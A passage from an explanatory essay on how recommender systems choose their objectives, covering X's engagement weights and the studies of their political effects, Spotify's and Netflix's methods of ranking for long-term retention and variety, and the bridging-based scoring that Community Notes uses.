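| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The weight of a reply has fallen from 27 times that of a like to ten times. The list has no separate reward for a reply that the author engages with, but it has a new bonus for replies between people who follow each other. The bonus raises the reply weight on an original post from 5 to 20, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code. It adds almost nothing to a friend's post if the model predicts that the user will read it without replying.

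With the August weights, the owl photo scores 0.145 and the seat post 0.235 from likes, reposts and replies alone. The gap is narrower than in 2023, and a 0.25% chance that the user marks the seat post "not interested" is enough to put the photo first. If both authors are mutual followers of the user, the photo scores 0.22 and the seat post 0.835. The seat post would then stay ahead even with a 1% chance of "not interested".

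### What a weight means

The weights apply to predictions of how one viewer will react to a post, not to reactions it has already received. Many users misunderstood this when the numbers came out and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. One person's report does not subtract 234 points from the post's score for everyone else, but it could still affect what they see indirectly, through moderation or by becoming part of the data on which X trains the model.

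According to a comment in the code, the weights allow for how often people take each action as well as how much X values it. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. The possible like adds 0.05 points to the post's score, and the possible link copy adds 0.02, despite having 40 times the weight. If X gave both actions the same weight, link copying would hardly affect the ranking. An outsider therefore needs the typical probabilities as well as the weights to work out which reactions influence the feed most, but X's table gives only the weights.

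JOPR describes several adjustments that X makes after adding up the points:

- If a post's total is negative, the system squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive total.
- One post from a small account with few views can move up to around the fifteenth place, as a form of exploration.
- Each further post by the same author counts for less. The multiplier for an author's *n*th post is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, which gives 1, 0.625, 0.44 and 0.34 for the first four.
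- Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, which leaves original posts by followed accounts as the only ones without a discount.
- A last step trades some of the total score for variety, by penalising posts that are too similar to others in the list.

On a typical request, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. It selects 15 extra because separate rules may still remove some. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so X may hide a post from one user and show it to another for reasons unrelated to the score.

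### Changes since August

X has kept adjusting these weights. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. That penalty had risen in four steps since August.

In November X also added labels for posts that seem to push people into replying, sharing or clicking. X says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts labelled as reply bait. The December code looks up these labels while it builds the feed, but the last switch is not public, so Mick could not confirm that such posts lose their points. If they do, X now distinguishes between replies by how the author obtained them, which the 2023 formula did not.

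Another change would bring X closer to YouTube's older objective. In October Musk announced models that better predict how long a user will view a post and whether they will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not said when it would introduce them or how much weight their predictions would carry. Under the August weights, viewing time mattered little, since a post needed 125 seconds of expected viewing to gain as much as it would from a like predicted with certainty. A larger weight would make X rely more on a passive signal whose absence the Knight First Amendment Institute had praised in 2023.

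Outsiders cannot check that the public code is exactly what X runs. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted that an earlier partial release would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in setting priorities was uncertain. Since August, X has let users who post often download a file that shows whether X has labelled their account or posts. The file shows restrictions, but not how different weights would have changed a user's reach.

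### What the 2023 feed selected

The best evidence on what this kind of ranking selects comes from February 2023, about six weeks before Twitter published its formula. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts that participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what feelings each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because every participant rated both sets, differences between people could not explain the results.

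| Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm's tweets | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| expressed anger | +0.47 |
| expressed hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| had a stronger political leaning | +0.24 |
| improved readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| improved readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| were of a kind readers wanted to see, all tweets | +0.06 |
| were of a kind readers wanted to see, political tweets | −0.18 |

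The ranking added to the anger that was already common in what people had chosen to follow. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

The algorithm's tweets made readers feel slightly happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, by 0.27 SD, and somewhat sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back. This was the only one of the five main predictions that the data did not support.

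Tweets from the other side made up 16% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, compared with 11% of those in the chronological feed. The share from the reader's own side hardly changed, at 50% and 48% respectively. These results do not fit the idea that ranking by engagement isolates people from the other side. The algorithm also showed people more hostility than the chronological feed did.

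The difference between the last two rows of the table is perhaps the most important result for the choice of objective. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection over all tweets, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, which is made without predicting what they like. A model trained on replies and clicks can correctly predict that a political tweet will get a reaction and still select one that the reader would rather not have seen.

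#### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what readers said they wanted. For each reader, they scored roughly 20 tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want to see more like it. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores and broke ties at random.

This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side. Readers rejected attacks on their own side but kept attacks on their opponents. A feed that follows stated preferences in this simple way may therefore be calmer but more politically one-sided.

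Breaking ties differently can partly solve this problem. Many tweets have the same score because there are only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed satisfied stated preferences just as well, greatly reduced divisive content and did not reinforce echo chambers. The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from for each person, half of them already picked for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool for polite posts from the other side, but nobody has tested whether readers would want those too.

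The study has other limits. Its participants were younger than the average American and more likely to be Democrats. They rated tweets one at a time in a survey, which prompts more thought than scrolling does, and their feelings just after reading a tweet may not last. The algorithm's feed could also include tweets from strangers, while the chronological one could not, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reordering tweets from the effect of adding new ones.

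### Posts that conflict with their readers' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked at values instead of emotions. It found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the values users said they held.

The researchers trace this to engagement itself. People may like a post because they agree with it, or reply because they want to argue. A weighted sum adds the two reactions as though both were approval. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which comes from the university that led the study, describes the result as mistaking outrage for interest.

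In the hand-scored example, replies determine which post ranks higher. With the August 2026 weights, the seat post scores 0.235 and the owl photo 0.145. If replies had no weight, the seat post would score 0.035 and the photo 0.12. A user who dislikes the seat post enough to argue with it therefore raises its predicted value, and each argument trains the model to predict more of them. Pressing "not interested" would have the opposite effect, but a user who is arguing may not think to do it.

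Replies still provide some evidence. A reply can be a thank-you, a question or the start of a good conversation, and Facebook weighted comments heavily to encourage such replies. A system that ignored replies would lose that information. The alternatives are to work out what a reply expresses, or to ask users about their values directly and rank by the answers.

The effect was also larger for Democrats, who got more of the posts that clash with their values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), which adds that the exact reason is unclear. X may have more conservative posts that provoke replies, in which case the same formula would pick more posts that Democrats object to without treating the parties differently. Democrats may also be more likely to reply to posts they disagree with. Or X may promote conservative accounts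 in some other way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the posts available to each user with the ones the system picked, and to know how likely each user was to reply.

The finding shows which posts the feed amplifies, but not whether seeing such posts for months changes anyone's opinions. Testing that would require an experiment that assigns people to different feeds.

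### Switching the feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment, which ran in the summer of 2023. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because any user could choose between the For You and Following tabs. The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States, and the researchers paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

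Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two tests. The first compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compared people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

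| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | −7.4 | +0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
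| Followed at least one political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant except the last, which narrowly misses the usual threshold. None of the differences in the second column are significant. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% CI 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. It had no detectable effect on party identification, affective polarization or well-being.

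Too little data is unlikely to explain the asymmetry. About 3,800 people started on the algorithmic feed, three times as many as started on the chronological one. If switching the algorithm off had reversed the 4.7-point change in priorities, a test of that size would almost certainly have detected the reversal.

#### Why switching off does not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants and found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news media. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed.

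A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. If the algorithm shows a user several posts by a conservative activist and the user follows that activist, the activist's posts keep arriving after the user switches the algorithm off. Someone who has used For You for years may already follow accounts it suggested, so switching to Following for seven weeks would remove only part of the algorithm's influence on their feed.

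This may also explain the null results on Facebook, where the researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. The X results cannot prove this explanation, because the Facebook experiment differed in other ways, including the platform, the election campaign and the questions about opinions.

Only 556 of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed agreed to share data on which accounts they followed. The researchers did not assign people to follow or avoid particular accounts, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect on opinions. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the majority who kept the default, and might react more strongly to the algorithm. About 85% of participants said they stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The published effects compare people by assigned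 feed, including those who did not stick to it, so they probably understate the effect on those who did.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarization, whereas in the February 2023 survey the algorithm's political tweets made readers feel worse about the other side. Both results can be true, because survey participants reacted to one tweet at a time, while Gauthier and colleagues asked about general feelings towards the parties weeks later. Many small reactions may fade instead of adding up. People may also have formed their view of the other party long before, and find it easier to change their minds about a recent event. Later experiments that re-ranked hostile political posts on X did change feelings towards the other party, so the null result does not show that feeds cannot affect these feelings.

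### The formula, the supply of posts and the owner

None of the three studies changed only the weights. In both comparisons with a chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had posts from strangers, moderation filters and the boost for subscribers, as well as the weighted sum.

The link to the engagement objective is strongest for replies and reader satisfaction. The formula counts reactions regardless of motive, users in February 2023 did not want the political tweets it selected, and in 2026 the feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' values. Switching the algorithm on also raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, the kind of result X designed it to produce. These findings make it likely that optimising for engagement causes a good part of the extra anger, even though the weights have not been tested individually.

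The conservative tilt is harder to explain. No term in the published formula refers to politics, but the formula can still favour one side if that side posts more, or posts things that get more replies. The tilt also seems to be older than Musk's ownership. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content. Their own experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. This timing makes it less likely that Musk's politics fully explain the tilt, although the new management could have strengthened it.

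Some decisions clearly belong to the owner. Twitter chose to multiply subscribers' scores, which would favour whichever political side bought more subscriptions. X chooses the weights, writes the rules that remove posts before or after ranking, and changes the supply of posts by deciding which banned accounts may return. Critics also accuse Musk of promoting his own posts. An analysis debated on Slashdot found that views of his posts rose by 138%, and reposts by 238%, after he endorsed Trump in July 2024. The endorsement was major news and would have attracted attention under any ranking, so the increase alone cannot show that X changed the algorithm.

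Writers on Twitter may have adapted to the ranking by 2023, as BuzzFeed and several political parties said they had on Facebook. If so, the formula also affects what people post, and comparing the two feeds would understate how much anger the objective produces in total.

Since August 2026, outsiders have been able to examine part of this question. Coleman says people can run X's ranker and scoring system themselves. Researchers could score one fixed set of posts with a reply weight of 5 and then 0, and count how many hostile or conservative posts lose their places. The supply of posts and all the owner's other decisions would be the same in both runs. The test could not show how writers would respond to the new weights, because the posts would already exist.

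## Spotify and Netflix: good means variety and a subscriber who stays

X's formula scores reactions that come within seconds or minutes of someone seeing a post. Netflix and Spotify's paid service charge the same monthly fee whether a subscriber uses the service for two hours or fifty, so they care whether that person is still paying next year. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention, or keeping members, the company's "north star", but they say it is impractical to train on retention alone.

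One difficulty is that few people cancel in any given month. Suppose 2% of subscribers do, and a better recommender would cut this to 1.98%. An A/B test would need about 8 million subscribers in each group to detect the difference reliably. The outcome also comes late, so a model trained on results that take 60 days to collect has no results yet for a show released last week.

Retention has many causes besides recommendations, such as price and free time. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. It is also unclear which recommendation should get the credit. A listener may find a podcast through search and return to it because the home page keeps showing it, and Spotify has separate teams for search and the home page.

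### Early signals in place of retention

Medical researchers often judge a heart drug by its effect on blood pressure, because heart attacks take years to count. A short-term measure with this role is called a surrogate outcome. Engineers can combine several early signals into one number, a surrogate index:

*r* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Each *z* is an early signal. The engineers choose the weights that best predict the long-term outcome *y* in past data, by minimising Σ(*y* − *r*)². Suppose *y* is the number of days out of 60 on which someone listens, and the fitted weights are 5 for each active day in the first week and 2 for each show followed. The index then predicts 26 days for someone with four active days and three shows followed. If a new ranking adds 0.1 active days to the average first week, the index predicts a gain of half a day over the two months.

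*Impatient Bandits* (2023), a paper on podcast recommendation at Spotify, states two of the assumptions behind this method. The new ranking must affect the long-term outcome only through the early signals, and the relationship between the two in the old data must still hold in the new data.

The weights can also be wrong because people with more free time watch more this week and are more likely to keep their subscriptions, as *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) points out. Part of the weight on viewing therefore reflects free time, which a recommender can't change. The estimated effect on retention can even be in the wrong direction. If loyal subscribers go from 10 hours a week to 13, and an equal number of wavering ones go from 3 hours to 2 and start cancelling, average viewing rises while the service loses subscribers.

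*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, and that the short-run version of the target metric is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-run effect.

They named content quality as an exception. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than the comparison group.

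Netflix has tested the simple approach on 200 of its own A/B tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days with effects measured on day 63, and the statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the early predictions missed up to 35% of the changes that had a clear benefit by day 63. Both figures are possible if most changes have no clear effect. If 10 changes in 100 are real successes, a method that misses four of them and gets everything else right still matches the day-63 conclusions 96% of the time.

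### How Spotify trains for a listening habit

Maystre and colleagues made the problem smaller by predicting whether a listener will form a habit with one particular podcast, instead of predicting everything the listener will do in the app. Their method has three steps:

1. An existing model predicts how likely the listener is to play the show if Spotify recommends it.
2. The system summarises the listener's history with that show and works out how a play would change it.
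3. A "stickiness" model predicts future listening to the show from each version of the history, with and without the play.

In simplified form, the value of a recommendation is

value = *P*(play) × (predicted listening after a play − predicted listening without one)

Suppose a listener has a 20% chance of trying a celebrity interview and an 8% chance of trying a weekly history show. Playing the interview would lead to 1.5 more days of listening over two months, and playing the history show would lead to 9. The expected gain is 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.3 days for the interview and 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 days for the history show. A system that maximised plays would still recommend the interview.

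In one A/B test, this method raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected. Some of that increase could have replaced other listening, but a larger test also found significant improvements across the whole app.

New podcasts have no 60-day records to learn from. An expanded version of *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that updates its estimate of each show's 60-day appeal daily, based on whether listeners return, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. The system draws a random value from each show's plausible range and recommends the show with the highest value, so a promising but uncertain show still gets some exposure. Spotify now uses this idea in production.

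### Netflix's rewards

Netflix trains its recommender on a reward that depends on what a member does with a title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. A member may take weeks to finish a series, so a second model predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far. When a recommendation model does better on past data but not in A/B tests, Pan and colleagues usually attribute this to a reward that does not fully match long-term satisfaction.

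*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Netflix ranker, a language model that reads a member's history as text and scores the whole catalogue. Its training, like YouTube's, gives some choices more weight than others. Satisfaction weights favour viewing that tends to come before return visits, wider exploration of the catalogue or sustained use. Netflix also uses weighting to balance films, series, games and live events. In a four-week test on about 10% of traffic, the new ranker raised the company's core metric by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain at Netflix's scale. Because the satisfaction weights come from correlations in past data, they may partly reward the habits of people who would have stayed anyway.

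### Diversity, novelty and calibration

A listening habit can consist of the same show every week, so researchers also measure several other qualities of a recommendation list. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) reviews these measures. Diversity is how much the items differ from one another, novelty is how unfamiliar they are to the person, and calibration is how closely the list matches the mix of the person's past tastes.

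Suppose 70% of someone's listening is jazz and 30% is folk. If every jazz track has a slightly higher predicted chance of being played than every folk track, ranking by that chance fills a ten-track list with jazz. A calibrated list would have seven jazz tracks and three folk tracks. For someone who plays only jazz, a list of ten jazz tracks would be perfectly calibrated but have no genre diversity.

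A common measure of diversity is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *s* ln *s*

where *s* is the share of plays in each category. A playlist with five jazz tracks, three folk and two soul has *H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. With nine jazz tracks and one folk track it would be 0.33, and with ten jazz tracks it would be 0.

Entropy treats all categories as equally different, so moving from jazz to soul counts as much as moving from jazz to Gregorian chant. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) instead represents each song as a vector, placing songs close together if they often share a playlist. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the songs they played and the mean of those songs' vectors, so a lower score means more varied listening. In two dimensions, a listener who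 played songs at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.95, while one who played songs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score 0.71.

### Varied listeners stay longer

Anderson and colleagues calculated this score for tens of millions of Spotify subscribers in July 2018 and checked who was still active a year later. The table compares people who listened about equally often, with figures in percentage points above or below the average for all users.

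| | Narrowest listeners | Most varied listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Had left, least active subscribers | +30 | +5 |
| Had left, highly active subscribers | +3 | −7 |
| Had started paying, most active free users | +3 | +38 |

Most people also chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify's playlists and radio stations chose for them. People whose listening became more varied over the year had shifted towards choosing their own music.

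These differences are large, but they do not show that variety keeps people subscribed. As Anderson and colleagues note, an enthusiastic music lover may both listen widely and stay. Adding folk songs to a casual listener's playlist would not turn that person into an enthusiast, and might be annoying. People's scores were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart, which suggests that variety is partly a lasting trait.

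Experiments offer some support for a causal effect of variety. Sigerson and colleagues cite a YouTube test in which more varied home page recommendations increased the number of people who watched something each day, and the effect grew over more than four months. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* identified behaviour that predicts more frequent visits five months later, and added it to a recommender's reward. According to Maystre and colleagues, this improved some longer-term outcomes. But the useful signals included repeated consumption as well as diversity, so the result cannot be credited to variety alone.

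### The podcast experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports Spotify's test of personalised podcast recommendations on 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast in the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try". One group got the shows most popular with people of their age, gender and country. The other got shows that a neural network picked for them, based mainly on their music history.

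| | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| People who played any podcast | +36.3% |
| Entropy of categories, among people who played one | −11.5% |
| Difference between listeners' tastes | +6.0% |

Each listener's podcasts became more alike, while different listeners' choices became less alike. Personalisation also changed who listened, so the fall in entropy is not a clean causal estimate. Someone who tries a first podcast has had little chance to build up variety. Holtz and colleagues therefore looked at people who would have listened under either version, and estimated that their average entropy fell by 0.07. This group also played slightly fewer podcasts, so the whole rise in streams came from new listeners.

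Personalisation raised average entropy by 21% if people who played nothing count as having zero entropy. It narrowed the range of podcasts played by people who would have listened anyway, and introduced many others to podcasts. The measure is also flawed, because a single show tagged "comedy" and "stories" has an entropy of 0.69, so some of the fall in listeners' entropy may come from their playing shows with fewer tags.

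The effects shrank quickly after the test, when Spotify temporarily removed the row. Two weeks of exposure had little lasting effect on habits, but years of it might have more.

Other experiments have found the opposite pattern, in which each person's consumption becomes more varied but the group's becomes less so. Holtz and colleagues explain how this can happen with four users who each consume a different item: A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B, each person goes from one item to two, while the group goes from four to two. In music streaming, *Follow the guides* (2021) found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener.

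### What Netflix's recommendations add

Netflix cannot easily learn what people would watch without its recommender, because it recommends what they already seem likely to enjoy. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, first released in 2025, estimate this with a model of daily choices. Its data cover about 2 million American users and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. The chance that a viewer picks title *j* is

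*P*(*j*) = exp(*v*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(*v*ₖ + *b*ₖ))

Here *v* is how well a title fits the viewer's taste, which the model works out from past viewing. The bonus *b* applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and depends on its place on the home page. The 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day.

With a catalogue of two titles, *v* = −2 and *v* = −3, a viewer who gets no recommendations has an 11.4% chance of watching the first, a 4.2% chance of watching the second and an 84.4% chance of watching neither. Recommending the second title with a bonus of 1.1 raises its chance to 11.6%. The first title's chance falls to 10.5% and the chance of watching neither falls to 77.8%, so most of the second title's gain is extra viewing.

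The model relies on the random exploration in Netflix's system to separate taste from the effect of recommendations. The researchers checked it against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shifts.

They then simulated three replacements for the current system. Engagement here means the chance of watching anything on a given day, and concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing.

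| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration on few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, as in the Netflix Prize | −4% | +37.5% |

The current system therefore gets more viewing than any of the three, and spreads it almost as widely as random recommendations would. Moderately popular titles gain most from being matched to the right viewers. The 4% may overstate the progress since matrix factorisation, because the comparison used an untuned version. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out the possibility that people would trust worse recommendations less.

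The concentration figure measures viewing across the whole audience. If four people each watch only one title, and each picks a different one, viewing is spread evenly over four titles but no individual has any variety. The Netflix result therefore does not contradict the narrowing in Spotify's experiment.

Like YouTube's watch time, the amount people watch on Netflix does not show how much they benefit. The model counts a title as watched after a set number of minutes, whether the recommendation saved someone a long search or kept them up late. Zielnicki and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, make no precise claim about viewers' welfare, but they expect higher retention to reflect some benefit. Paying for another month is stronger evidence of benefit than pressing play, although some people forget to cancel. The Netflix researchers' case for valuing variety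 rests partly on the correlation Anderson and colleagues found, so the same doubt about cause applies.

### Listeners, artists and the platform

Artists want exposure, listeners want music they like, and the platform wants revenue. Jannach describes the same conflict in hotel booking, where the site may earn more by recommending slightly dearer rooms, and hotels that get too little exposure may leave. The simplest way to combine such interests is again a weighted sum:

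score = *w*₁ × listener's enjoyment + *w*₂ × artists' exposure + *w*₃ × platform's profit

To see how the choice of method matters, leave profit aside and compare five invented playlists.

| Playlist | Listener's enjoyment | Share of plays for little-known artists |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 5% |
| B | 0.76 | 20% |
| C | 0.66 | 28% |
| D | 0.60 | 40% |
| E | 0.70 | 15% |

Playlist E is worse than B for both parties, so nobody should choose it. The other four form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, where switching from one playlist to another helps one party but hurts the other. A scores highest with a weight of 1 on enjoyment and 0.2 on exposure. Raising the weight on exposure to 0.5 puts B first, and raising it to 1 puts D first.

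Whatever weight the platform chooses, B or D scores higher than C. But C wins if the platform instead maximises enjoyment under the constraint that little-known artists get at least 25% of plays. Constraints also suit promises to one party, such as a minimum number of views for each paid job advertisement.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) proposes learning the weights on different objectives by choosing those that best serve one overall goal, such as retention. If that goal is retention, exposure for little-known artists counts only as far as it helps keep subscribers. A platform that values this exposure for any other reason has to include it in the overall goal or set a minimum amount.

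## Ranking for agreement across political divides

On social media, a post that pleases one political side can anger the other. Platforms usually rank posts by a weighted sum of one user's predicted reactions, which ignores how everyone else would react. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, where X uses it to choose which corrections to show under misleading posts, not to rank a feed.

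### How Community Notes finds agreement

Twitter started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, a test that a large group with one political view could pass by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with a form of matrix factorisation, the method that was popular in the Netflix Prize:

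*r̂*(*u*, *n*) = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The number μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful note *n* is after accounting for the other terms. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. Training works out raters' positions from how they have rated other notes, without anyone labelling them as left or right.

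Netflix wanted a prediction for each customer. X needs only *i*ₙ, which is one score for everybody. The training loss is

Σ (*r*ᵤₙ − *r̂*ᵤₙ)² + 0.15(μ² + Σ*i*ᵤ² + Σ*i*ₙ²) + 0.03(Σ*f*ᵤ² + Σ*f*ₙ²)

The penalty on the note's own term, *i*ₙ, is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors. The model therefore fits the ratings with the viewpoint factors as far as possible, and *i*ₙ becomes large only if raters with different viewpoints find the note helpful.

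According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note is currently published only if its own term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) puts the limit on a note's own term for "not helpful" at −0.08. Notes between the two limits need more ratings.

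In the invented example below, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoint factors are −1 for raters on the left and +1 for those on the right. According to Laprevotte, the penalty on *i*ₙ has the same effect on X's current data as adding about nine neutral ratings that pull the score towards zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 18 of 18 | 8 of 10 |
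| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of ratings that are helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Viewpoint factor *f*ₙ | −0.55 | 0 |
| Note's own term *i*ₙ | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Result | needs more ratings | shown |

For note B, each helpful rating is 0.8 above μ and each unhelpful one is 0.2 below it, so the total is 16 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 12. Dividing by 20 real ratings plus 9 imaginary ones gives 0.41. Note A has a higher total of 14, so without the viewpoint factor it would score 14/29 = 0.48 and appear on X. With the factor, the model attributes most of note A's support to left-leaning people rating a left-leaning note. The 84% rule would have done the opposite, accepting note A and rejecting note B.

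The nine imaginary ratings also delay a good note until enough people have rated it. With half as many ratings in the same proportions, note B would score 6/19 = 0.32. It needs about 18 ratings with that mix to reach 0.40.

Laprevotte points out that a helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note has 18 ratings that average 0.6 above the model's predictions, which puts it exactly at the threshold (10.8/27 = 0.40). A politically neutral but very generous rater then marks it helpful. If that rating is only 0.3 above the prediction, the score drops to 11.1/28 = 0.396 and the note no longer qualifies.

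X still uses one viewpoint scale, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), although it says in its documentation that it expects to add more as the data grow. People on the left and right could therefore agree on a note that divides people in some other way, such as by nationality, and the model would have no separate factor for that disagreement.

### How well the notes work, and how late they arrive

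Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter compared several ways of choosing notes in a survey in December 2021. People who saw notes picked by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes picked by the 84% rule. The matrix factorisation notes also seemed more helpful to both parties, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Twitter used this survey to choose the method, and picking the best performer this way tends to overstate its advantage. In a second survey in April 2022, which set a lower bar for notes than X requires for publication, the reduction in agreement was 26%.

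In A/B tests on Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Later studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

Most misleading posts spread before a note can have this effect. X publishes 9% of proposed notes, and those appear on average 26 hours after the post. Roughly 80% of the post's engagement has usually happened by the time a note is visible. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, published 6% of the notes its users proposed. It uses notes instead of third-party fact-checkers, as Meta's *Community Notes* explains.

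Some of the delay comes from the number of ratings a note needs. Laprevotte found about 530,000 notes that met every main condition except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed if they had kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. After their first day, 44% of the older notes in this third received no ratings from raters whose votes count. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger, on eight measures, than that of several notes X has already published. On past data, this would have added about 36,000 notes, and a sample of raters judged them about as good as the notes that only X's own rule published.

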